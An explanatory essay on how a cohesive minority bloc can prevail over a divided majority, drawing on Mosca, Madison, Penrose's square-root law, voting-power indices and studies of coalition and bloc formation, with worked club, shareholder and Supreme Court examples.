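# How a small, united minority can prevail over a divided majority

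## What it takes for a minority to get its way

A minority, meaning any part of a group smaller than half, can win a vote if its members act together and the members of the majority do not. Political scientists, economists, physicists and social psychologists have studied how this happens and how large the minority must be. Their answers range from a tiny fraction of the group to nearly half, mostly because the studies differ in what counts as winning and in what the rest of the group is doing.

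*Minority Rule*, a 2014 Pacific Standard column, recounts a simple example from *Party Government*, a 1942 book on political parties by the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. Twelve boys want to elect a leader for their club, but each votes for himself, so they all tie with one vote. Then one boy agrees to vote for another in return for favours once he is in office. The other ten still vote for themselves, so the two boys choose the leader with two votes against one for each of the others.

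The deal works only because the club gives the post to whoever has the most votes. If winning required seven of the twelve votes, the pair's two votes would not be enough. The deal also works only until the others do the same. Three of the remaining ten can make their own pact and win by three votes to two, and four can then beat the three. This continues until a pact has seven members, because the other five cannot outvote it. Much of the literature on the subject concerns why the ten might keep failing to form a larger pact.

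### The terms, with a hundred people

Suppose 30 members of a 100-person club want to sell the clubhouse. If the 30 always vote the same way, they are a bloc, which writers on politics often call a "faction". Cohesion is the degree to which members of a group stick to one choice, even when some would prefer another. If ten of the 30 vote differently whenever they dislike the agreed position, the club has a bloc of 20 and ten sympathisers.

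Widmann (2012) points out in *Club voting with probabilistic preferences* that a member of a voting club may have to vote for something other than their first choice to keep the club united. This raises the question of why anyone would commit to a club. When asked why Austria always votes with the rest of the EU in the United Nations Assembly, Austrian officials usually answer that a small country cannot achieve anything on its own.

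*A Theory of Political Parties* (Bawn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) uses numbers to illustrate a more exact answer from the political scientist Thomas Schwartz. Three legislators, A, B and C, each have a bill from which its author would gain 3 and the other two would each lose 1. If they all vote on the merits, every bill fails by two votes to one and everyone gets 0. If A and B agree to pass each other's bills and defeat C's, each gains 3 from one bill and loses 1 from the other, for a net gain of 2, while C loses 2. But C can offer to vote for A's bill if A drops B's. A would then gain 3 instead of 2, and C would lose 1 instead of 2. The pact between A and B therefore lasts only if A keeps its promise to B even though A would gain by breaking it.

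The other 70 members of the club are a divided majority if they would beat the 30 by acting together but disagree about what to do. Suppose the club votes by plurality rule, so the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. If the 70 split between keeping the clubhouse as it is and renovating it, one of those options must get at least 35 votes, so the sale loses. With a third rival option, such as renting the clubhouse out, the 70 could split 25, 25 and 20, and the sale would win with 30 votes.

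A quota is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. On a yes-or-no question with a simple majority, the quota is 51 votes, so the 30 need 21 more. With a quota of three quarters, they still cannot pass anything alone, but they can block any proposal because the other 70 fall five votes short. At three fifths, the quota Pacific Standard gives for overcoming a filibuster in the US Senate, 30 votes are too few even to block a proposal, which would take 41.

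### Mosca: why the few can organise

Gaetano Mosca (1858–1941), an Italian political scientist, argued in *Elementi di scienza politica* (1896), known in English as *The Ruling Class*, that an organised minority governs and the majority obeys in every society, and that this has little to do with voting rules. In the third section of the second chapter, he takes up the objection that, while a single ruler clearly needs a minority behind him, it is less clear why minorities should command majorities rather than the reverse.

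Mosca's explanation is organisation. Each member of the majority stands alone against the whole of the organised minority and cannot resist it. And the minority can organise precisely because it is a minority, since a hundred people reach an understanding more easily than a thousand do. So a hundred who always act in concert will beat a thousand whom they can take one by one. (Economists later added a further reason, free riding, which means leaving others to pay for something from which one will benefit anyway.)

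Mosca concludes that the larger a political community is, the smaller the ruling share of it can be. The English version on Quotewise, a quotation site, says the share "will" be smaller, but Mosca's Italian has *può essere* ("can be"), which is easier to defend. Even this weaker claim follows only if the number of people who can keep up an understanding with one another grows more slowly than the population, which Mosca takes for granted. If the limit is about a hundred people, for example, they make up a tenth of a town of a thousand but a thousandth of a city of a hundred thousand.

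Mosca's historical evidence is weaker than his argument, because the rulers he describes usually have some advantage besides organisation. He acknowledges that they also have, or inherit from people who had, some quality that their society prizes, such as skill in war or wealth. In Poland, by his account, tribal chiefs picked some villagers to fight and excused them from farm work. At first the position was so unattractive that some peasants turned it down. Over generations the fighters became nobles, took everything the peasants grew beyond bare subsistence, and forced back those who ran away. When peasants came to complain, King Casimir the Great merely asked whether they had no sticks and stones. The anecdote fits Mosca's thesis, since the peasants presumably had plenty of both and did not act together. But the nobles also had swords and a lifetime of practice, so the case doesn't show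 how much of their power came from weapons and how much from acting together.

When Mosca calls minority rule "inevitable", he means that some minority always rules, though any particular one can lose power. He says that if the masses threw out their rulers, another organised minority would have to emerge from among them and govern. *On the Ruling Class* (1939), an English excerpt from later in the same chapter, traces the decline of the Venetian aristocracy to the time when its nobles stopped commanding the galleys.

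Schattschneider saw something similar inside political parties but drew a milder conclusion. According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of graduate students' notes on *Party Government*, he thought the 27 million people who voted for Roosevelt in 1940 could not possibly control the Democratic Party, and that a group of insiders controlled it instead. But each party's insiders have to compete with the other's for voters, and he thought democracy lay in that competition.

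### Madison's presumption

Mosca argued that a hundred people acting together will defeat a thousand who are not united, because the hundred can deal with the thousand one at a time. They lose that advantage where a community decides by ballot. If each of the thousand dislikes what the hundred want, they will vote it down by ten to one, even if they have never discussed it.

James Madison relied on the majority's ability to outvote a minority when he argued for the new US Constitution in the tenth *Federalist* essay, in November 1787. *Federalist 10* (2024) defines a faction as a number of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a common passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole. This is narrower than a bloc, which need not have harmful aims. Minority factions did not greatly worry Madison. In the extract in Monticello's *The Federalist Number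 10* (2017), he says that the majority can defeat such a faction "by regular vote". The faction may "clog the administration" and "convulse the society", but it cannot carry out its designs under the forms of the constitution. He thought a majority faction far more dangerous, because the vote offers no protection against it.

If all 100 club members vote on the sale as a single yes-or-no question and 70 oppose it, the sale fails 70 to 30, however united the minority is. Any explanation of how a minority prevailed must therefore identify which of these conditions did not hold.

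Madison's concession that a minority can clog the government has also held up. Shortly before the US government shutdown of autumn 2013, according to Pacific Standard, 22 percent of Americans said they supported the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and about twice as many viewed it unfavourably. Barely one member of Congress in ten claimed to belong to it. The magazine credits this group with bringing the federal government to a halt, which it could do partly because it belonged to the party that controlled the House of Representatives. But the health care law it was trying to stop survived.

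Madison's cure for majority factions, a large republic, creates a problem for his own argument. In the passage reprinted as Macmillan's *Document 7.5*, he argues that a small society will probably contain few distinct parties and interests. A large republic contains many, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppressing anyone and will find it harder to act together if it does. Mosca says nearly the same about size and regards it as the reason the few rule. I think both effects are real on either man's premises, and they conflict, because the variety that keeps an oppressive majority from forming can also divide the majority that was supposed to vote the minority down.

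### Five ways for 30 to beat 70

Madison's presumption needs the 70 to vote, to vote on the same question, and to vote against. The 30 can win when any of this fails:

- The 70 cancel out: on a yes-or-no question they split 35 to 35, and the 30 turn a tie into a win by 65 to 35, an effect that Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, analysed in the 1940s for what he called a "resolute" group.
- The 70 scatter: they spread their votes over several rival options, and none of these reaches 30.
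- The 70 give in: they care less about the matter than the 30 do, or need the 30's consent, and let them have their way.
- The 70 stay away: only 25 of them turn up, and the 30 win even if all 25 vote against.
- The 30 convert them: the 30 hold to their position until enough of the others come to share it.

Bawn and colleagues argue that organised groups in the United States concentrate on party nominations because most citizens pay little attention to general elections and even less to nominations, and few vote in primaries. In their invented example, shepherds want a tariff on imported wool. Most voters complain about the price of clothes but know nothing about tariff policy, so the shepherds have a good chance of electing one of their own. Teachers, clergy and coffee growers join them, and the coalition wins several elections that attract little attention. Then a Sunday ban on alcohol,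 which the clergy wanted, costs the saloon keepers money. The saloon keepers organise, persuade the teachers and coffee growers to join them, and win. In this example, the first group to organise keeps its advantage until another group organises too. It shows only that the argument is consistent, and Bawn and colleagues concede that decisive tests of their theory against its rivals are hard to find.

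### What "critical mass" can mean

A minority's critical mass is the smallest size at which its effort succeeds, though writers apply the term to quite different kinds of success. The term comes from nuclear physics, where it means the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction.

One way a minority can get its way is by deciding a vote. The critical mass depends on the number of votes needed to win and on how everyone else votes. In a yes-or-no majority vote among 100 people, a bloc of two is enough if the other 98 split evenly, but it takes 51 if all the others are opposed. Nobody's opinion changes, and the bloc has to turn up again for the next vote.

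A minority can also get its way by making participation self-sustaining, as in a strike or a street protest. A person's participation threshold is the number of others they must see taking part before they join. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 are ready to strike, and each of the other 70 will join after seeing 31 others out. If only the 30 walk out, no one follows. If they persuade one more person, the remaining 69 join too. The critical mass is therefore 31, and it would be 60 if the 70 needed to see 60 others out. The 70 may have favoured the strike from the start and only been afraid to go first.

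A minority can also prevail by converting others, which takes time and leaves people with a new opinion or a new convention (a behaviour people follow because they expect others to follow it). Researchers who model this process often include committed agents, who never change position, and look for a tipping point, the share of committed agents at which the group moves from one stable state to another. That share depends on factors such as how often people meet, how readily they change, and whether the other side has committed agents of its own, rather than on a quota.

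A figure for one of these therefore can't be applied to the others. The 30 can win the vote to sell the clubhouse by 30 to 25, 25 and 20 without changing anyone's mind. They can persuade 25 of the other 70, which would be remarkable, and still lose with 55 votes where the quota is 60. They can march through town, draw nobody after them, and win the ballot the following Sunday because most of the others stay at home. Schattschneider's two boys were 17 percent of their club, but that doesn't mean 17 percent of a town can start a general strike or change the town's religion.

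## A bloc among voters who cancel each other out

The 30 members who want to sell the clubhouse win easily if the other 70 split 35 to 35. If each of the 70 decided by tossing a coin, an exact split would happen only about one time in ten, but the 30 don't need one. They lose only if at least 51 of the 70 vote against them, which would happen less than once in 10,000 such votes. A much smaller bloc would also do well against coin tossers. How small it can be depends on how many other voters there are and how closely their voting resembles coin tossing.

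### Penrose's square root

Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, credit Lionel Penrose with first defining "a priori" voting power, in 1946. This is the power a voter has under the voting rules alone, regardless of anyone's opinion on the question. Penrose measures it by the probability that the voter is decisive, meaning that the others split so that this voter's vote settles the result. He assumes that the others vote independently and that each is as likely to vote yes as no.

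To apply this to a bloc, count each yes among the n other votes as +1 and each no as −1, and add them up. The total is the others' net margin. Its average is zero, because yes and no are equally likely. Each vote has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent votes add up, so the margin has a variance of n and a standard deviation of √n. When n is large, the margin closely follows the normal distribution (the bell curve). A bloc of r voters is decisive when the others' margin, in either direction, is smaller than r. This gives

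P(bloc is decisive) = 2Φ(r/√n) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies less than x standard deviations above its average.

With a million other voters, √n is 1,000. A typical result is about 500,500 to 499,500, so a bloc of 1,000 can often reverse it. By the formula, this bloc is decisive 68 percent of the time, and a bloc of 2,000 is decisive 95 percent. A single voter is decisive in about one election in 1,250.

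The bloc gets its way more often than it is decisive, because the others sometimes vote its way anyway. In the 32 percent of votes where the bloc of 1,000 can't change the result, the others favour its side half the time, so it gets its way 68 + 16 = 84 percent of the time. In general, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is half the sum of one and the voter's influence (Grimmett, 2018, *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*). For the single voter among a million, this comes to 50.04 percent.

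Penrose published a simpler formula in 1952, in which a bloc's power is proportional to the number of votes it holds. With a small correction by Lindner and Machover, it gives about 0.8 × r/√n here. Under either formula, a bloc of 100 is decisive 8 percent of the time, but for a bloc of 1,000 the simpler one gives 80 percent instead of 68. Penrose's condition was that the bloc be small compared with all the votes, as 1,000 in a million is. The formula is accurate only if the bloc is also small compared with √n.

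A bloc needs 100 members to be decisive 68 percent of the time among 10,000 other voters, and 10,000 members among 100 million. Its share of the electorate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent because random votes cancel out more completely in a larger crowd, even if all groups can organise equally easily. Mosca also thought the ruling share of a community could shrink as the community grew, but his reason was that small groups organise more easily.

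### When the others lean

Now suppose that each of the million others votes against the bloc with a probability of 51 percent instead of 50. On average they vote it down by 510,000 to 490,000, so the bloc has to make up 20,000 votes. The standard deviation of the margin is still about 1,000. A bloc of 1,000 could win only if their margin against it fell 19 standard deviations below its average, which in practice never happens. A bloc of 18,000 wins about 2 percent of the time, one of 20,000 wins half the time, and one of 22,000 wins 98 percent of the time.

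When the other voters lean against the bloc, a larger electorate makes it harder for the bloc to prevail. The margin due to the lean grows in proportion to the number of voters, while the margin due to chance grows only with the square root of that number.

| Other voters | Bloc that is decisive 68% of the time if they toss coins | Votes to make up if they lean 51 to 49 against |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 2 |
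| 2,500 | 50 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 2,000,000 |

In a club of a hundred, nobody would notice a 51 to 49 lean, and a bloc of ten could ignore it. Above 2,500 voters, the lean is a bigger obstacle to the bloc than chance. The coin-toss formula is therefore most misleading in large electorates, where its results are most striking.

Even so, 20,000 votes in a million is a small minority. If the other voters' lead against the bloc is a fraction m of their votes (0.02 for a 51 to 49 split), the bloc needs a share of m/(1 + m) of all the votes, including its own. That is 2 percent when the others split 51 to 49 against it, 17 percent at 60 to 40, and a third at 75 to 25. If the others are unanimous, the bloc needs half, and Madison's presumption holds in full. The share a bloc needs can therefore range from a tiny fraction to nearly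 half, depending only on how evenly the rest divide.

### What real elections look like

*Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) tested whether real electorates divide as evenly as if every voter had tossed a coin. If they do, the margin between two parties, as a percentage of the vote, should halve each time the number of voters quadruples. The paper fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. An exponent of −0.5 would match this square-root rule, and an exponent of 0 would mean that large elections are no closer than small ones.

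For the votes of the American states in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, so quadrupling the electorate narrows the margin by only a fifth. In contested elections to state legislatures, the US House and the US Senate, and in European national elections from 1950 to 1998, the exponents were also all closer to 0 than to −0.5. The data as a whole were roughly consistent with −0.1.

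Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings in opinion that move many voters at once, such as those that follow a recession or a scandal. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it consisted of 38 independent Vermonts, its result would vary about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but forecasters are hardly more certain about California than about small states. To test the explanation, they removed the national swing from each congressional district's presidential vote and grouped the districts at random into imaginary states. The random grouping removed anything that neighbouring districts had in common. The exponent in the shuffled data was −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 expected from independent coin flips. I find this more persuasive than the first result, because the square-root rule reappears once the shared swings are gone.

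Gelman and colleagues describe an election forecasting model that had errors of about 3.5 percent at the state level. Suppose the model predicts a tie among a million voters, and that 3.5 points is the standard error in one party's share. The standard error of the margin is then 7 points, or 70,000 votes. By this rough calculation, even in a race forecast as a tie, a bloc would need about 70,000 votes to be decisive 68 percent of the time, which is 70 times Penrose's figure.

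The dispute between Gelman and colleagues and the defenders of Penrose's measure is mostly about how many votes each state or country should have in a federal body. Penrose thought that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million, because one citizen's chance of deciding a national vote falls with the square root of the population. His defenders reply to the election data that a constitution shouldn't depend on how people happen to vote. The economist Dennis Leech, for example, justifies counting all combinations of votes equally by appealing to each voter's right to choose. Gelman and colleagues answer that a model can treat all voters equally without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely, since it can allow for neighbours tending to vote the same way. Whoever is right about constitutions, a bloc that wants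 to predict whether it will win an election needs to know how people actually vote.

A different defence starts from what Penrose was trying to describe. *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd* (Uzunova, 2021) argues that he developed his index to deal with questions far beyond voting, including urgent social issues of the Cold War. On this reading, the coin tosses stand for people who know little about a question and have no stake in it, so voters whom a party has spent months persuading are the wrong example. The voters who know nothing about tariffs in Bawn and colleagues' story of the shepherds would be a better one. Since Penrose's work, experiments with schools of fish have examined how uninformed members affect a determined minority.

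This partly reconciles Penrose's argument with some of the election data. Indifference makes it plausible that people have no strong lean of their own, but it doesn't make them independent of one another. People who know nothing about a question may be especially likely to follow the same headline or the same order of names on the ballot paper, and in a large crowd a small push in one direction produces a margin much larger than √n.

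### Why votes move together

Voters can fail to be independent in several ways, with very different consequences for a bloc. Kirsch (2007), in *On Penrose's Square-root Law and Beyond*, studied two of them. He wanted to know the expected margin in a country's popular vote as a guide to how much weight the country should have in the EU's Council, but a bloc has to overcome the same margin.

In his "collective bias" model, each proposal comes with a shared lean between −1 and 1, which might come from a church, an economic interest or the media. At 0 each person is equally likely to vote yes or no, at 0.02 each votes yes with a probability of 51 percent, and at 1 everyone votes yes. Once the lean is fixed, people vote independently. If the typical size of the lean stays the same however large the population is, the expected margin grows in proportion to the population and the square-root law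 fails. The law holds only if the lean shrinks faster than 1/√n as the population n grows. With a million voters, 1/√n is a thousandth, which corresponds to a split of 50.05 to 49.95. Few questions worth organising a bloc over are likely to divide a country that evenly.

In Kirsch's second model, each person tends to vote as the others do, with no outside lean, and a number β measures how strong this tendency is. The model comes from physics, where it describes how the tiny magnets in a piece of iron line up. When β is below 1, the square-root law still holds, but the margins are larger. At β = 0.75 they are twice those of coin-flip voting, so a bloc among a million voters needs 2,000 votes instead of 1,000. When β is above 1, the population tips to one side or the other, and the margin becomes a fixed fraction of the population. At β = 1.05, the lead is already about 37 percent of the votes,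 roughly 68 to 32. A bloc among a million voters would need some 370,000 votes to overturn it, assuming its stand didn't affect how the others vote.

Kirsch still recommended square-root weights for long-lived institutions. He argued that patterns of agreement within a country change within a few years, that churches, parties and unions are losing influence in modern societies, and that small countries need more protection from large ones than large ones need from small ones. These may be good reasons to give a council such weights, but they do not make the voters in any particular election independent.

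Grimmett compares a single voter's chance of being decisive among a million voters under majority rule in three cases. If the others toss fair coins, the chance is about one in 1,250, as above. If the others all have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the chance falls to one in a million. If the shared probability is always either one third or two thirds, so that opinion is never balanced, the chance written as a decimal starts with more than 25,000 zeros after the decimal point.

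In these last two cases, the voter is still on the winning side 75 percent and 67 percent of the time, because the voter usually leans the same way as most others. So winning often is weak evidence of influence. A small, disciplined party that wins three votes out of four may be deciding them, or it may just agree with most people.

Voters who neither share an opinion nor copy one another can still lean the same way if each has some information about the same fact. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a legislature voting on an economic policy that may raise or lower inflation. A majority wants higher inflation and a minority wants lower inflation. No member knows for certain which the policy will bring, but each has a private hint. Han and colleagues proved that a large group of voters has a stable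 way of voting that nearly always produces the result the majority would want if it knew the truth, as long as no coalition above a certain fraction of the members can coordinate. That fraction stays above zero even when the majority is barely more than half.

The threshold grows in proportion to the number of voters, not its square root, because the voters' independent private hints are better than coin tosses. In the stable arrangement, the option that the majority would want if it knew the truth is expected to get more than half of the votes, whether the policy raises or lowers inflation, and its margin is a fixed fraction of the total. A coalition has to overcome that margin, so two hundred well-coordinated members may be powerful in a body of a thousand and irrelevant in a body of a million.

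### One large shareholder among many small ones

The two best-known measures of voting power differ greatly on the power of a large shareholder. Suppose one shareholder has 20 percent of a company's votes, countless small shareholders hold the rest, and a proposal needs half the votes to pass. Penrose's measure, also called the Penrose-Banzhaf index after him and the American lawyer John Banzhaf, puts the large shareholder's power at nearly 100 percent. The Shapley-Shubik index, which the game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced in 1954, puts it at 25 percent.

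The large shareholder is decisive when the small ones cast between 30 and 50 of their 80 points in favour, which is between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of their votes. If the small shareholders toss coins, and there are enough of them, they split almost exactly 50 to 50, so the large shareholder is decisive nearly 100 percent of the time. Now suppose that the small shareholders share a lean, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent in favour. The large shareholder is then decisive a quarter of the time, because the range from 37.5 to 62.5 percent covers a quarter of the possibilities.

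The 25 percent is the Shapley-Shubik index. Shapley and Shubik define it by lining up the voters in a random order and finding the one whose votes bring the running total up to the quota. The large shareholder is equally likely to be anywhere in the line, so the votes ahead of it are equally likely to total anything from 0 to 80 points. It completes the quota when that total is between 30 and 50, which again is a quarter of the range. For a single large voter with a share w of the votes, the index is w/(1 − w), or 0.2/0.8 here. Kirsch credits the mathematician Philip Straffin with showing that the Shapley-Shubik index always matches the result when voters have a uniformly distributed shared lean, while the Penrose-Banzhaf index matches the result when they vote independently.

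Gelman and colleagues also note that some writers treat the Shapley-Shubik index as a measure of how much a voter can expect to gain from a decision, such as a share of the spoils, rather than how often the voter determines it. On that view, 25 percent and 100 percent could both be right, since they would measure different things.

The election evidence against Penrose has much less force for a shareholder of this size. Suppose the small shareholders are evenly balanced on average, with a shared swing that has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, like the state forecasting errors above. The large shareholder is decisive whenever their split is within 12.5 points of even. That is more than three standard deviations, so it is decisive over 99 percent of the time. Under the same swings, a bloc of 0.1 percent would be decisive about 1 percent of the time. The coin-toss assumption therefore causes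 little error for a bloc of 20 percent, but it is badly misleading for one of 0.1 percent. It would also mislead for the larger bloc if the small shareholders had a strong habitual lean, for example because most of them follow the board's recommendation.

Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, calculated both indices for two companies from his earlier research on the London Stock Exchange. The results depended heavily on how concentrated the shares were. In Conder Group, the largest shareholder had 35 percent of the votes, the second 12.5 percent and the third 8 percent. Leech scaled each index so that the shareholders' power adds up to 100 percent. The largest shareholder had 92 percent of the power by the Penrose-Banzhaf index and 51 percent by the Shapley-Shubik index. The second largest, despite holding an eighth of the votes, had 0.3 percent and 9 percent respectively.

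In Aurora, where the largest shareholder had only 2.9 percent, both indices were close to 3 percent. Leech's explanation is that the number of voters matters less than how finely the votes are divided among them. One measure of this, the Laakso-Taagepera index, is one divided by the sum of the squared vote shares. It gives the number of equal-sized shareholders that would be just as fragmented. The index is between six and seven for Conder Group, although the calculation includes 78 shareholders, and at least 34 for Aurora.

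Leech could see only the 18 largest holdings in Conder Group and assumed that the rest were as large as they could be. This probably makes the 92 percent too low, since it rises to 99 percent if the unseen shareholders are infinitely small. A more serious limitation is that he calculated both figures from shareholdings, not voting records. Each figure shows how much control a 35 percent holder would have if the others voted as its index assumes. To decide between 92 and 51 percent, we would need to know whether the small shareholders' votes usually split evenly or swing widely between proposals.

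A second large shareholder can reduce the power of the first. In one of Leech's examples, two shareholders have 20 percent each, small shareholders hold the remaining 60, and a proposal needs 51 percent. If the small shareholders split 30 to 30, a proposal needs 21 more points, so neither large shareholder can pass it without the other. Penrose's measure gives each of them half of the power. If the large holdings are 30 and 10 percent instead, only the first shareholder can pass a proposal without the other, so it has all the power.

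### Three or more options

When voters rank more than two options, the members of a bloc may get a better result by agreeing to submit rankings that differ from their true preferences, perhaps putting a strong rival last. Researchers call this coalitional manipulation, and they study how large a coalition must be to make a particular candidate win.

The bloc again needs on the order of √n members, under conditions that resemble Penrose's. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) describes an earlier result by Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein for rules that award points by position in the ranking. If the bloc grows more slowly than √n as the electorate grows, its chance of changing the result goes to zero. If it grows faster than √n, its chance of being able to elect any candidate it likes goes to one. This is because, as with two options,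 when voters draw their rankings independently and the candidates are evenly matched, chance alone separates the candidates' totals by something like √n points.

Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer extended this in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (2008) to rules that turn each vote into a list of scores, add up the lists, and choose a winner based only on the order of the totals. They knew of no commonly studied voting rule outside this class. If the coalition's size is at most proportional to n^p, where n is the number of voters and p is less than ½, the chance that it can manipulate a random election is at most proportional to n^(p − ½). For a coalition of B = n^p voters, this bound is proportional to B/√n, the same ratio that determines a small bloc's influence when there are two options.

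*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) cites Condorcet's 1785 remark that each voter has very little influence in a single-stage election with many voters. It also cites a lower bound on the chance that a coalition of B voters out of n can change the result. The chance is at least a constant times B/√n for coalitions of up to √n voters, under rules that always elect an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote, if there is one. Under these rules, a small coalition's influence is low but shrinks no faster than B/√n as the number of voters grows.

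Mossel and colleagues studied coalitions of size c√n, where n is the number of voters, which lie between the sizes that are powerless and those that are all-powerful. As c increases from zero, the chance of success rises smoothly towards one, with no critical size at which it jumps. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) reports simulated elections under a rule in which voters rank the candidates and the count eliminates the weakest one at a time, passing that candidate's votes to the voters' next choices. A coalition of about √n could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time, and the transition from failure to success did not become sharper with more voters.

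Mossel and colleagues also proved how large c must be to guarantee success, but their guarantee is much weaker than the simulations might suggest. With three candidates and voters who are equally likely to choose any of the six possible rankings, their formula gives a c of about 460 for a coalition to have a 95 percent chance of being able to elect any candidate it chooses. In an electorate of a million, that is a coalition of about 460,000. The true requirement may be far smaller, because proofs of this kind are meant to show that a constant exists, and the one they give is often larger than necessary. The theorem therefore supports the claim that the required share shrinks as electorates grow, but it is not a useful guide to how many people a campaign should recruit.

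The proof also relies heavily on the assumption that every candidate keeps at least some fixed chance of winning, however large the electorate becomes, and that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution. This assumption plays the role of the fair coin. Mossel and colleagues exclude candidates whose chance of winning shrinks to zero as the electorate grows, and note that a coalition would need to be a fixed fraction of all voters to elect one.

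## How blocs form, and blocs inside blocs

The formulas for a bloc's power assume that its members vote as one. Members seldom agree on everything, so a bloc needs some way of deciding its position. Members who lose the internal vote can still be better off overall.

In *Voting Blocs, Coalitions and Parties*, Eguia (2006) considers an assembly of five that decides by simple majority. Each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal. If all five vote independently, a member gets the result they want whenever at least two of the other four agree with them, which happens 11 times in 16. If three members instead hold a private vote first and then all vote with its majority, they control the assembly. Each of the three then gets their way whenever at least one of the other two in the bloc agrees with them, which happens 12 times in 16. The two outsiders drop to 8 in 16.

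The pact changes the result only when two members want one thing and the third sides with both outsiders. The two would lose without the pact but win with it, so each change pleases two members and disappoints one. Eguia proves that, in general, forming a bloc never lowers its members' combined rate of success, and that deciding the bloc's vote by an internal simple majority raises it most. But some members may gain much less than others, or be worse off.

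A larger bloc wins more often, but each member has less say in what it does. Leech and Leech (2004), in *Voting Power and Voting Blocs*, calculated this trade-off for a legislature of 100 whose members vote as if tossing coins. A member voting alone is decisive about 8 percent of the time. A bloc of 13 is decisive in the legislature 83 percent of the time, and each member is decisive within the bloc 23 percent of the time, so each member is decisive in the legislature 19 percent of the time. Members' power is greatest at this size, so the 13 have no reason to admit anyone else. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the best size for members is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters. Among 10,000 voters, each member of a bloc of 140 is decisive about seven times as often as they would be if nobody had organised.

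### Who wants to leave

In another of Eguia's examples, an upper house of 100 needs 51 votes to pass a bill. Fifty liberals favour every bill and 20 conservatives oppose every bill. Each of the 30 moderates favours a third of the bills, and ten of them favour any given one, so every bill passes by 60 to 40. Then all the moderates and ten conservatives form a bloc. The bloc's internal vote goes 30 to 10 against every bill, so all 40 members vote no and the bill fails with 50 votes in favour. Each moderate now gets the outcome they want on two thirds of the bills instead of one third.

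Any one moderate would do better still by leaving. When she opposes a bill, it fails without her help, and when she favours it, it passes by 51 to 49, so she always gets her way, at the expense of those who stayed. Every moderate has the same incentive to leave, which makes the bloc unstable. The conservatives have no such incentive. Eguia shows that, under fairly general conditions, a bloc holds together if its least sympathetic member, such as the most liberal member of a conservative party, gains from belonging.

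One remedy is a stricter internal rule, such as letting members vote as they like unless three quarters of the bloc agree. With all 40 present, the 30 opponents are exactly three quarters. If a moderate who opposes the bill has left, only 29 of the remaining 39 oppose it, which is too few to bind the others. Ten moderates then vote yes, and the bill passes by 60 to 40. The moderate who left now gets her way only a third of the time, so she is better off staying. The bloc generally gives up some victories under the stricter rule, because its members are free to vote as they like whenever they are closely divided.

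The members can also agree that the bloc forms only if everyone joins, so that nobody can leave and still enjoy its victories. But Eguia (2007) shows in *A Theory of Elections and Voting Blocs* that excluding the most reluctant member, with that member's consent, can sometimes benefit everyone. He compares this to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, in which Britain and Denmark agreed to a European monetary union that left them out.

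These temptations are strongest in blocs whose members nearly always lean the same way. Eguia calculated the largest stable blocs for an assembly of 101 with two equal parties, each deciding internally by simple majority. If members favour their party's usual side 55 percent of the time, each party can sustain a bloc of 31. At 70 percent the limit is 13, and at 90 percent it is 3. When a party leans heavily one way, a member already knows how the internal vote will go. By leaving, she gives up almost no influence and no longer has to vote against her wishes on the rare occasions she disagrees. Such a party also has less need for discipline, because its members would mostly vote together anyway.

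### Rival blocs

A bloc gains largely at the expense of outsiders, who can respond by forming their own. Gelman illustrates this with nine voters who each vote by coin toss. With no blocs, each has a 27 percent chance of deciding the outcome. If three form a bloc, their chances rise to 39 percent and the other six voters' fall to 16. If the six then form two blocs of three, all nine have a 25 percent chance, less than they started with. Gelman calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by making a certain choice, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone makes it.

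Eguia found the same pattern in US Supreme Court decisions. He took the 419 non-unanimous decisions from 1995 to 2004 in which all nine justices took part, treated each justice's vote as their true preference, and recalculated the results as if some justices had formed blocs. If Ginsburg, Souter and Breyer, three of the four liberals, had always voted the way most of them preferred, they would have reversed 20 decisions. One was *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), in which the Court ruled five to four that police could arrest a driver for a seatbelt violation. Souter voted with the five, but Ginsburg and Breyer would have outvoted him inside the bloc.

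The bloc would have given Ginsburg a net gain of 12 decisions, and Souter and Breyer four each. Stevens, the fourth liberal, would also have gained 12, without having to vote against his own view. But the three most conservative justices, Rehnquist, Scalia and Thomas, would have had good reason to form their own bloc in response. The table gives each justice's net change in decisions won, compared with a Court without blocs.

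| Justice | Only their own side forms a bloc | Both sides form blocs | Only the other side forms a bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ginsburg | +12 | −5 | −9 |
| Souter | +4 | −7 | −13 |
| Breyer | +4 | −3 | −9 |
| Rehnquist | +1 | −7 | −10 |
| Scalia | +13 | −3 | −12 |
| Thomas | +3 | −9 | −14 |

All six do better if their own side forms a bloc, whatever the other side does, but they all do worse if both sides form blocs than if neither does. O'Connor, a moderate who belongs to neither bloc, gains the most, at nine decisions.

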